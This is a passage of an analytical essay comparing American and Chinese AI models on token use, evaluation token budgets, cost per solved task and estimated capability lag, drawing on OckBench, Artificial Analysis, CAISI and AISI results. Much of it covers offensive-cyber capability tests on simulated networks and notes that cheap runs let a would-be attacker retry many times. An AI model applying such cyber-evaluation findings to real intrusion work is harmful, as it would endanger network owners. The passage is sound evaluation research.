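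The ratio depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated 11 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7 but only 2.9 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, and all three scored within two points of each other. Anthropic cut token use by almost three-quarters between those two versions, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The difference in token use between the countries would look modest if Opus 4.6 represented the US and very large if GPT-5.4 did.

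GPT-5.4's average token use on the mathematics problems fell as effort increased, when it should have risen. It was 4,646 tokens at low effort, 3,235 at medium and 659 at high. Du and colleagues leave failed requests out of their token averages, and the overall average at high effort matches what it would be if about 18 of the 100 mathematics requests had failed. The longest answers may therefore be missing from the count.

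GPT-5.5 can be used to check the headline ratio, because its token counts rise with effort in every subject. If accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of tokens between the low and medium settings, GPT-5.5 reaches 82.5% at about 3,300 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would then use 25 times as many tokens for the same score, which supports the headline ratio. But this estimate is very uncertain, because with 200 problems, a score of 82.5% could be off by about five points either way depending on which problems are on the test. Moving five points down the GPT-5.5 curve raises the ratio to 41, and moving five points up lowers it to 11.

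Even 11 is a large ratio, but it would be smaller on ordinary work, because Du and colleagues kept the problems on which the models' answers differed most in length. Models that tend to write long answers will therefore look worse than they would on a random sample. Du and colleagues also ran the models at temperature zero where they could, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token and causes some models to get stuck repeating themselves. In a side experiment with a small Qwen model, they got their most stable results at its recommended temperature of 0.6.

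Model size probably explains part of the difference. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 21.5% of the problems using 116,000 tokens per problem, while the 397-billion-parameter model solved 67.5% using 26,000. If a country's developers release smaller models, its models will tend to use more tokens for that reason alone.

OckBench allows few comparisons at equal token use, because the Chinese models ran at one setting each and wrote far more than most of the American ones. GPT-5.5 used 13,271 tokens, and the test doesn't show how DeepSeek-V4-Flash would score with that many. Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Opus 4.6 did use similar amounts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher. A Chinese model can lead when the American model is older. Kimi K2.5 scored 72.5% with about 34,500 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, scored 43.5% with about 36,000.

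OckBench is good evidence that in spring 2026 the leading open Chinese models generated many times more tokens than OpenAI's models to get the same answers. It doesn't provide a multiplier that applies to every Chinese model or every test.

### Token counts on a broader index

The Artificial Analysis index covers more kinds of work, and the company did not choose its tests to expose long answers. However, its output limits differ between models because each reasoning model may write as much as its developer permits, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company reports how many output tokens each model used.

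Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about 132 million output tokens to complete the index, 21% fewer than the 166 million used by the model it replaced, Kimi K2.6. K3 also scored 13 points higher.

The saving did not extend to every kind of task. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, which was not yet part of the index. Kimi K3 used 120,000 output tokens per task, nearly three times the 42,000 that the older Kimi K2.6 used. It also took 83 turns per task instead of 54, where a turn is one round of writing and using tools. Its work was much better, with an Elo score 732 points higher.

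The token count for the same model changes when Artificial Analysis changes its tests, so only counts from the same version of its index are comparable. Kimi K3's count was 132 million in July. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Kimi K3 (Max)* then gave 160 million for a later version of the index, on which the model scored 44 instead of 57. For version 5, the latest, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* gives a count for the model at low effort, which can be compared with those for GPT-6 Astra.

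| Model and setting (index version 5) | Score | Output tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 52 | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 55 | 25.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 55 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 54.3 |
| Kimi K3 (low) | 17 | 32.1 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 55 and Kimi K3 scored 17 when each used 32 million tokens, which is close to a like-for-like comparison. The 38-point difference is much larger than the 9 points between the two models at maximum effort on the earlier version. Some of the difference may come from the harder tests in version 5, and some from Kimi K3's "low" setting, which Moonshot added after launch and which may work badly. GPT-6 Astra is also seven weeks newer than Kimi K3.

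Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*. That is 11 points below GPT-6 Astra at max effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 39 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra took 19. Time per task depends on how quickly the provider's computers produce tokens as well as on how many the model writes. A faster service for the same Kimi model got the same score in 17 minutes, so the longer time doesn't necessarily mean that Kimi used more tokens than GPT-6 Astra.

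Token use also differs widely between models from the same country. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the two American models both scored 53, but GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000. At every effort setting of GPT-6 Astra, no model from either country scored higher with fewer tokens.

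The order was less clear a year earlier. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reported in November 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking had used 140 million tokens on the index, twice as many as GPT-5 and 2.5 times as many as DeepSeek V3.2. By those ratios, DeepSeek V3.2 used about a fifth fewer tokens than GPT-5. Adjusting for token use would therefore have counted against one leading Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and slightly in favour of another, DeepSeek V3.2.

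Developers can also train models to be brief. Du and colleagues further trained a small DeepSeek model, which averaged 41,415 tokens on mathematics problems, with a length penalty that was stricter on easy problems than on hard ones. Its average token use fell by 43%, and its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%. The model was weak and the gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, but the experiment suggests that some of the extra text was unnecessary. A gap in token use measured in May could therefore be out of date by autumn.

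### Whether the counts are comparable

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so the same paragraph can count as more tokens for one model than for another. That would make the first model look wordier than it is. Du and colleagues measured this effect by running one model's complete OckBench output through several widely used tokenizers. The totals differed by at most 10%.

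Willison found much larger differences for a single sentence. His request for a drawing of a pelican counted as 10 tokens for OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 4.6, 30 for Claude Opus 4.7, 25 for Claude Fable 5 and 95 for Kimi K3. The tokenizer probably doesn't explain Kimi K3's high count, because the word "hi" alone counted as 86 tokens, which suggests that Moonshot adds about 85 tokens of hidden instructions to every request.

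One short sentence is a poor sample, and fixed additions may also have inflated the Claude counts. But if Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same tokenizer as Fable 5, and the ratio of 2.5 held for long texts, it would explain most of the difference between 78,000 and 27,000 tokens per task. It could not explain a ratio of 26, so the tokenizer objection is serious for differences of two or three times but weak for the largest ones on OckBench. The tokenizer difference would also mean that Claude Opus 4.7 shortened its text by more than its token count suggests.

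Running every model's output through one tokenizer would make token counts comparable, but many providers of closed models don't release the reasoning text. They do report how many tokens it contained, and Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* states that the company includes reasoning tokens whether or not it can see the text. Customers pay by these counts, so a provider has little reason to understate them. Anyone can check an open-weight model's count by running the model.

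Parallel attempts are harder to account for. A provider could have a model work on a problem eight times at once, with 5,000 tokens per attempt, and return only the best answer. If it reported only that attempt's tokens, the count would be 5,000 instead of 40,000, and the model would look very efficient. OckBench and Artificial Analysis both rely on what the provider reports, so their counts would miss the other 35,000. Artificial Analysis itself runs some of its tests three or five times, but it averages the results rather than picking the best.

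Output counts also exclude input tokens. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* figures, the model took in 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million, largely because agents repeatedly reread files and their own earlier steps. Two models with the same output count may differ considerably in input.

### When only the best answer matters

Some users have no reason to care how many tokens a model uses. A company looking for a flaw in a valuable drug candidate wants the right answer and can wait an hour for it. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon should assume that this person will use the highest setting. These users should compare each model's highest score, because adjusting for tokens would understate what models that use more tokens can do. On OckBench, the best Chinese result is 7.5 points behind the best American one without that adjustment.

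Even for these users, the evaluator has to establish the highest accuracy each model can reach. GPT-5.5's accuracy was still rising slowly at its highest setting, and a single result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash doesn't show whether more tokens would have helped it. If one model's accuracy has leveled off and the other's is still rising, the gap measured at today's token limits differs from the gap between the best answers the models can produce.

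Adjusting for token use matters more to someone who has to serve millions of requests with a limited number of chips, or who needs an answer in seconds. Even for them, tokens are an imperfect measure, because a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. An answer with more tokens can also cost less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's OckBench answers contain 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4's but cost about half as much.

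## How token limits affect tests of AI agents

A test of an AI agent gives the model a job and some software tools, such as a command line, and lets it work in steps. At each step the model reads the history so far, writes some reasoning and a command, and gets the command's output. The harness, the software that runs the test, adds all three to the history and sends the whole history to the model for the next step. The attempt ends when the model finishes, gives up or uses up its token budget, the evaluator's limit on how many tokens it may use.

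An agent reads far more than it writes because it rereads its history at each step. Suppose a hypothetical agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and at each step writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 from its tools. After 100 steps, it has written 50,000 tokens and read 10.1 million, nearly all of them text it had read before. After 200 steps, it has read 40.2 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading.

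Rereading takes little computation, though, because providers can keep a processed copy of the history, known as cached input, so the model doesn't have to reprocess it each time. Evaluators therefore have to decide which tokens count toward a budget of a million. The hypothetical agent could take 2,000 steps if only its own writing counted, but just 30 if everything it read counted too.

### CAISI's weighted tokens

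CAISI uses a compromise between the two. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. A token the model writes therefore counts in full, a token it reads for the first time counts as a quarter, and each rereading adds a fiftieth. These weights are close to some providers' relative prices. In the price list CAISI used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new input token for GPT-5.4 mini costs 17% as much as an output token, and a cached one costs 1.7%.

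For the invented agent, 100 steps produce 50,000 output tokens, 200,000 unique input tokens (assuming its earlier output counts once when it comes back as input) and 10.1 million total input tokens. The weighted total is 298,000, made up of 50,000 for output, 46,000 for unique input and 202,000 for total input. Total input makes up about two-thirds of the weighted total, even at a weight of 2%.

CAISI allows 1 million weighted tokens per task on two of its own tests, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. In PortBench, which is unpublished, a model must rewrite programs in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of difficult security puzzles. CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 real software problems. On ExploitBench, a public security test, it instead limits each task to 300 messages.

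The unit affects which models the limit hurts. The table compares the invented agent with a wordier one, which writes 2,000 tokens per step instead of 500 but is otherwise the same. The row for total tokens uses a limit that counts every token equally, taken from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Limit | Steps, brief agent | Steps, wordy agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 weighted tokens | 135 | 85 |
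| 1 million weighted tokens | 200 | 133 |
| 2.5 million total tokens | 49 | 37 |
| 300 messages | 300 | 300 |

The wordy agent loses about a third of its steps under CAISI's weighted budgets, a quarter under the limit on total tokens and none under the limit on messages. The leading Chinese models wrote much more than OpenAI's on OckBench. If they also write more when working as agents, they will lose more steps under weighted budgets than under the other two kinds of limit. The loss would be smaller if the harness dropped old reasoning from the history.

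CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of token budgets, along with differences in instructions and harness. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes. If token budgets lowered every model's score equally, the gap between countries wouldn't change, but the measured gap would be too wide if Chinese models ran out of tokens more often than US models on problems they could have solved. CAISI publishes only one score per model at one budget, so its results don't show whether this happened.

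### What a cut-off does to a score

If one model needs 80 steps for a task and another needs 150, a limit of 100 steps makes the second look incapable. With a limit of 200, both models would get the same score.

Very generous limits create a different problem, because many agent tests check answers automatically without limiting the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of finding the answer by luck at each step would succeed 39% of the time within 50 steps and almost every time within 800. Its score would then mostly measure persistence, which is useful when wrong attempts do no harm but less so when each one could break something or set off an alarm.

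DeepSeek V4 Flash seems to benefit from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports results by number of calls to the model on Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions. Most models stopped improving within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800. A limit of 50 calls would have made it look weaker relative to the other models. The paper estimates scores under lower limits by replaying finished runs. This avoids comparing unrelated runs, but a model that knew it had only 50 calls might have worked differently. On the paper's test of defensive security work, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement.

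A model that runs out of tokens on a task might still fail it with a higher limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model used its full 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A substantially higher limit barely raised its success rate, so it had probably been using tokens without getting closer to a solution. Evaluators need results at a second, higher limit to tell whether a model was stuck or needed more tokens.

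AISI ran such a test with Irregular, an AI security company. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that for about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million total tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. Models from November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older models. AISI cautions that these gains may not extend beyond cybersecurity, because METR's results suggest that some software tasks don't benefit in this way.

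If American and Chinese models gain equally from each doubling of the token budget, the gap in points will be the same at any shared budget. If the leading models gain more, as AISI's comparison of newer and older models suggests they might, larger budgets will widen the gap. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash suggest the opposite, at least on Cybench. A shared budget therefore makes a comparison fairer, but the size of the gap may still depend on which budget is chosen.

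Raising or removing a token limit lets models show more of what they can do, but it can also make a test too easy to separate the best ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its short security tasks so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI says that success rates without the cap are too high to work out how long a task the best models can handle.

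### What a larger budget is worth in months

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, used METR's method to measure the length of security tasks that AI models can complete half the time. The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours when it had 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had 10 million.

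That is a 3.4-fold increase, or about 1.8 doublings. Lyptus estimates that the length of tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress. If an analyst compared a Chinese model at 2 million tokens with an American one at 10 million, the difference in token limits alone could therefore add most of a year to the estimated gap.

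Ten months is probably too high an estimate of the gain from the extra tokens alone. According to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so the model got a second try as well as more tokens. If it had a 50% chance of solving a task, a second try after a failure would raise that to 75% even with the same number of tokens. The 10.5-hour figure is also extrapolated beyond the longest tasks in the study, which take experts less than seven hours.

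Lyptus estimated that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind closed ones, based on Z.ai's GLM-5. The 10-million-token result is only for GPT-5.3 Codex. GLM-5 might have gained more or less than GPT-5.3 Codex from the same token limit, so the result doesn't show whether the gap would change.

### AISI's lag study

AISI checked whether a larger token budget would change its estimate of the gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones. The two open-weight models it reports on, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese, and the closed models it matches them with are American, so it also compares the two countries' models.

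AISI first used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific security skill. Eighteen were at the level of someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and eight at expert level. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. (CAISI had put the same DeepSeek model eight months behind on a broader set of tests.)

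AISI then tested longer work on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was released.

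AISI summarizes these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured internally for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months on short tasks and seven on long ones. It understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on "The Last Ones", which must have been more than seven months if the model scored below a seven-month-old model that was already behind the frontier. AISI gives cyber ranges such as "The Last Ones" less weight because it has only a few of them.

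When AISI raised the limit on the short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. This is the best available evidence that the low limit wasn't creating the gap on those tasks, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so a Chinese model could improve by several weeks' worth of progress and still be closest to the same American model. AISI also used all 96 tasks in its collection for the 50-million-token test instead of 70, so the limit wasn't the only thing that changed.

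AISI made no such check on the ranges. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 there with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11, which suggests that it wasn't simply slow. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI also did no special tuning for the open-weight models, so it thinks its results slightly understate their best performance.

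### Whether counting cached input shrinks the budget

One objection to AISI's token limits is that they are smaller than they look because they include cached input. On this view, 100 million of AISI's tokens are equivalent to about 5 million in other tests, and a model that uses a lot of tokens can reach the limit before it has shown what it can do.

The objection is almost certainly right about how AISI counts. AISI describes its budgets in total tokens and estimated that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million input tokens would have cost $174 if they were new and $1.45 if they were cached. AISI's estimate only makes sense if nearly all of the 100 million were cached.

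But a budget of 100 million total tokens is still large by CAISI's standards. CAISI's formula counts each token as at least 0.02 weighted tokens, so 100 million total tokens equal at least 2 million weighted tokens, twice CAISI's largest budget. The limit of 2.5 million total tokens on short tasks is much tighter. The brief agent in the invented example reaches it after 49 steps, when it has used only about 96,000 weighted tokens, a tenth of what CAISI allows on PortBench. The objection is therefore strongest for short tasks, but AISI tried a budget 20 times larger on those tasks and found the same matches.

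Counting cached input hurts agents from either country if they take many steps or build up long histories, so it doesn't automatically favour the US or China. It hurts wordy models less than CAISI's formula does, as the table of invented agents shows. To find out whether it changes the gap on a particular test, an evaluator would have to let both countries' agents continue past the limit.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

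Kimi K3 used many more turns and tokens than Kimi K2.6 on Artificial Analysis' long office projects, so the limit on the ranges might matter most for Kimi K3.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the cyber range "The Last Ones" on average within 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

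In April, AISI had reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps and that an early version of Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. Kimi K3's 17 steps fall between them, which implies a backward-looking lag of roughly three to five months at its launch in July. American models had improved quickly in the spring, so this lag is shorter than one might expect from the 11.5-step gap between Kimi K3 and the current leaders.

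A higher token limit would probably have narrowed the difference in steps. AISI expects models to keep improving on its ranges beyond 100 million tokens, and the American models could gain at most 3.5 more steps on average, while Kimi K3 could gain 15. Some of that narrowing would come from the American models reaching the end of the range, rather than from Kimi K3 catching up in capability. The average doesn't show how many of Kimi K3's nine unfinished runs were still making progress when they stopped. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it rewards persistence more than a real network would.

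Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security. The two models performed about equally well, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months behind when it was released, or five when its weights became available. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

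Such comparisons are based on few runs. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts on one of the new ranges and Claude Mythos 5 finished two. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a difference of one run is almost no evidence of which model is better.

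Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Sol finished Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was already behind the American frontier on this range when it launched. We can't tell from Zero Energy how far behind it was, because it and GPT-5.6 Sol both failed the range.

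Epoch AI estimates a somewhat longer gap in security work than AISI does. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that index, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's newer estimate of four to five months is for a different Chinese model on different tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has narrowed.

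## Why adjusting for cost can point the other way

Counting tokens makes the leading Chinese models look worse, but many of them also charge much less per token. That is why DeepSeek-V4-Flash could cost about half as much as GPT-5.4 on OckBench despite its much longer answers. A model can also use fewer tokens and cost more. Kimi K3 used fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Moonshot had raised the price of a million output tokens from $4 to $15, as Willison noted at the launch. Output for the whole index therefore cost about $1,980 with K3, compared with $660 with K2.6.

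### From tokens to the cost of a solved task

Providers typically charge one price for new input, a lower one for cached input and the highest for output, which includes the model's reasoning. The cost of an attempt is the sum of the three:

cost per attempt = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide this by the success rate:

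cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average to solve a task, so each solved task costs four times as much as an attempt. This assumes that attempts are independent and the user can recognize a correct answer at no cost. If the model never succeeds, the cost per solved task is infinite.

Suppose an American model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens per task, or 10 cents per task. A Chinese model that costs a fifth as much per token but uses six times as many tokens would cost 12 cents per task. If the two models succeeded equally often, the Chinese model would be cheaper only if it used less than five times as many tokens. If it succeeded 60% of the time and the American model 80%, it would have to use less than 3.75 times as many to be cheaper per successful task.

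Failures are especially expensive when a person has to take over. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer when a human expert answers any question that the model can't answer for less than the expert would cost. On two-digit addition, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the expected cost per question was $14.57 with R1 and $8.07 with o1. Since R1's tokens were far cheaper, its higher total must have come from leaving more questions to the experts.

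List prices are often misleading in this way. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on nine sets of tasks. In the paper's first version, the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons. Leaving out the cost of reasoning tokens removed 70% of these reversals. Reversals occurred in both directions between US and Chinese models. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had a lower list price than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but cost $290 in total, against $37 for Haiku. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly lower list price than Kimi but cost $643. These totals don't account for accuracy, so a model that wrote short, wrong answers would look cheap.

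### CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.4 mini

CAISI has compared the costs of DeepSeek and American models twice, with different results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

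The range is wide partly because neither model is cheaper for every type of token. In CAISI's price list, DeepSeek charged 2.3 times as much as OpenAI for new input, about a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output. The table applies those prices to the hypothetical agent from the discussion of token limits. That agent takes 100 steps and rereads its history at each one.

| Type of token | Number | GPT-5.4 mini, cents | DeepSeek V4 Pro, cents |
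|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | 15.0 | 34.8 |
| Cached input | 9.9 million | 74.3 | 14.4 |
| Output | 50,000 | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Total | 10.15 million | 111.8 | 66.6 |

With identical token use, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 40% less than GPT-5.4 mini. But if the provider charged for all input as new, with no caching, DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $17.75 and GPT-5.4 mini $7.80. The amount of rereading and caching can therefore determine which model is cheaper, even if both write the same amount.

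CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Its estimated ability was 749 on CAISI's Elo-style scale, against 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is a reasonable way to find DeepSeek's closest American competitor, but it could have missed a cheaper American alternative for two reasons. Filtering by price per token removes any model that costs more per token but uses so few tokens that it costs less per task. The performance filter uses only public benchmarks, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported than on several others, including unpublished ones. The filter may therefore have removed cheaper American models that would have matched it on new tests. On the other hand, the result is little help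 in estimating how much a customer would save by switching from a large American model, which is the comparison many customers care about.

CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved. This avoids comparing one model's cost on easy tasks with another's on hard ones, but it leaves out what the models spent on failures. Each model solved about 32% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hard security puzzles, so the comparison there covers at most a third of the tasks. The full cost of a solved task is

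cost of a success + cost of a failure × (1 − success rate) / success rate

At a success rate of 32%, there are 2.1 failures for every success. A model that costs $1 per success and $2 per failure therefore costs $5.25 per solved task. Another model with the same success rate costs $1.40 per success but stops after 70 cents on a failure, so it costs $2.89 per solved task. CAISI's method would show the first model as cheaper.

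CAISI's cost comparison includes neither of its two held-out tests. CAISI left out PortBench because the comparison method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

### AISI's comparison with Claude

According to AISI, a cyber range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These costs are for equal numbers of tokens, not equal results. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not.

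AISI also gives the cost per task for tasks that both models solved every time.

| Comparison | Claude, per task | Chinese model, per task | Cost ratio per task | Cost ratio per 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 | 71 |

The difference between the last two columns gives a rough idea of token use. If the average price of a token was the same on both kinds of test, DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer than Opus 4.6. These estimates cover all tokens, which are mostly input, so they are consistent with the much larger ratios for output tokens on OckBench. They suggest that a Chinese model can use tokens sparingly in agent work.

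DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore 45 times cheaper than one American model and sometimes more expensive than another. Most of the difference comes from the choice of American model, but DeepSeek's prices had also changed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) gives DeepSeek V4's July output price as 87 cents per million tokens, exactly a quarter of the $3.48 in CAISI's May list. The price of cached input must have fallen too, because AISI's $1.19 for a whole run is less than the cached input alone would have cost at May prices. If all of DeepSeek's prices fell by three-quarters and GPT-5.4 mini's stayed the same, DeepSeek would be 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's comparison.

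The low cost of a run matters for misuse risk because an attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Claude Opus. The extra runs only help if each has some chance of success, and AISI's average results don't show whether that is true on the hardest steps.

### What a fixed budget buys

Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost of a task on its index, including tasks a model gets wrong. Its *Kimi K3 vs Claude Sonnet 5* explains that the figure covers new input, cached input, writing to the cache, reasoning and answers. The company doesn't divide this average by a success rate, so readers have to compare scores as well as costs.

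In July, Artificial Analysis put the cost per task at 94 cents for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 for roughly half the cost. But it was no longer cheap for a Chinese model, since GLM-5.2 cost 32 cents and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 4 cents.

One way to estimate the gap from these figures is to set a spending limit and compare each country's best model under that limit. The table uses only the models and effort settings quoted in the two July posts. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives more American results from the same week, including Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

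| Limit per task | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | none listed | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 | China |
| $0.35 | Grok 4.5, 54 | GLM-5.2, 51 | US by 3 |
| $0.95 | Grok 4.5, 54 | Kimi K3, 57 | China by 3 |
| $1.05 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | Kimi K3, 57 | US by 2 |
| No limit | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | US by 3 |

The lead switches between American and Chinese models three times as the cost limit rises. One increase of ten cents per task turns a Chinese lead of 3 points into an American lead of 2. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol at lower effort settings would probably have filled some of the gaps in the American data.

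A later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, includes those settings. On version 4.3 of the index, Kimi K3 scored 44 at max effort and cost $2.00 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 44 at "xhigh" effort, but cost $1.18. Its tokens cost a third more than Kimi K3's, but it used 20,000 output tokens per task instead of 48,000. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 and cost $1.99. A customer could therefore get the same score for 41% less, or three more points for about the same price, by choosing GPT-5.6 Sol.

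Tokens from Chinese models aren't always cheaper. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, tokens from the American model, Claude Sonnet 5, cost a third less than Kimi K3's. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $1.79 per task, only 21 cents less than Kimi K3, and scored 12 points lower.

Output tokens account for only part of these costs. Kimi K3's 48,000 output tokens cost 72 cents at list price, which leaves $1.28 for input. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis put Kimi K3's cost at $10.57 per task. Its 120,000 output tokens account for $1.80 of that, so comparing output tokens alone would miss more than four-fifths of the cost.

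### Paying for effort that a task doesn't need

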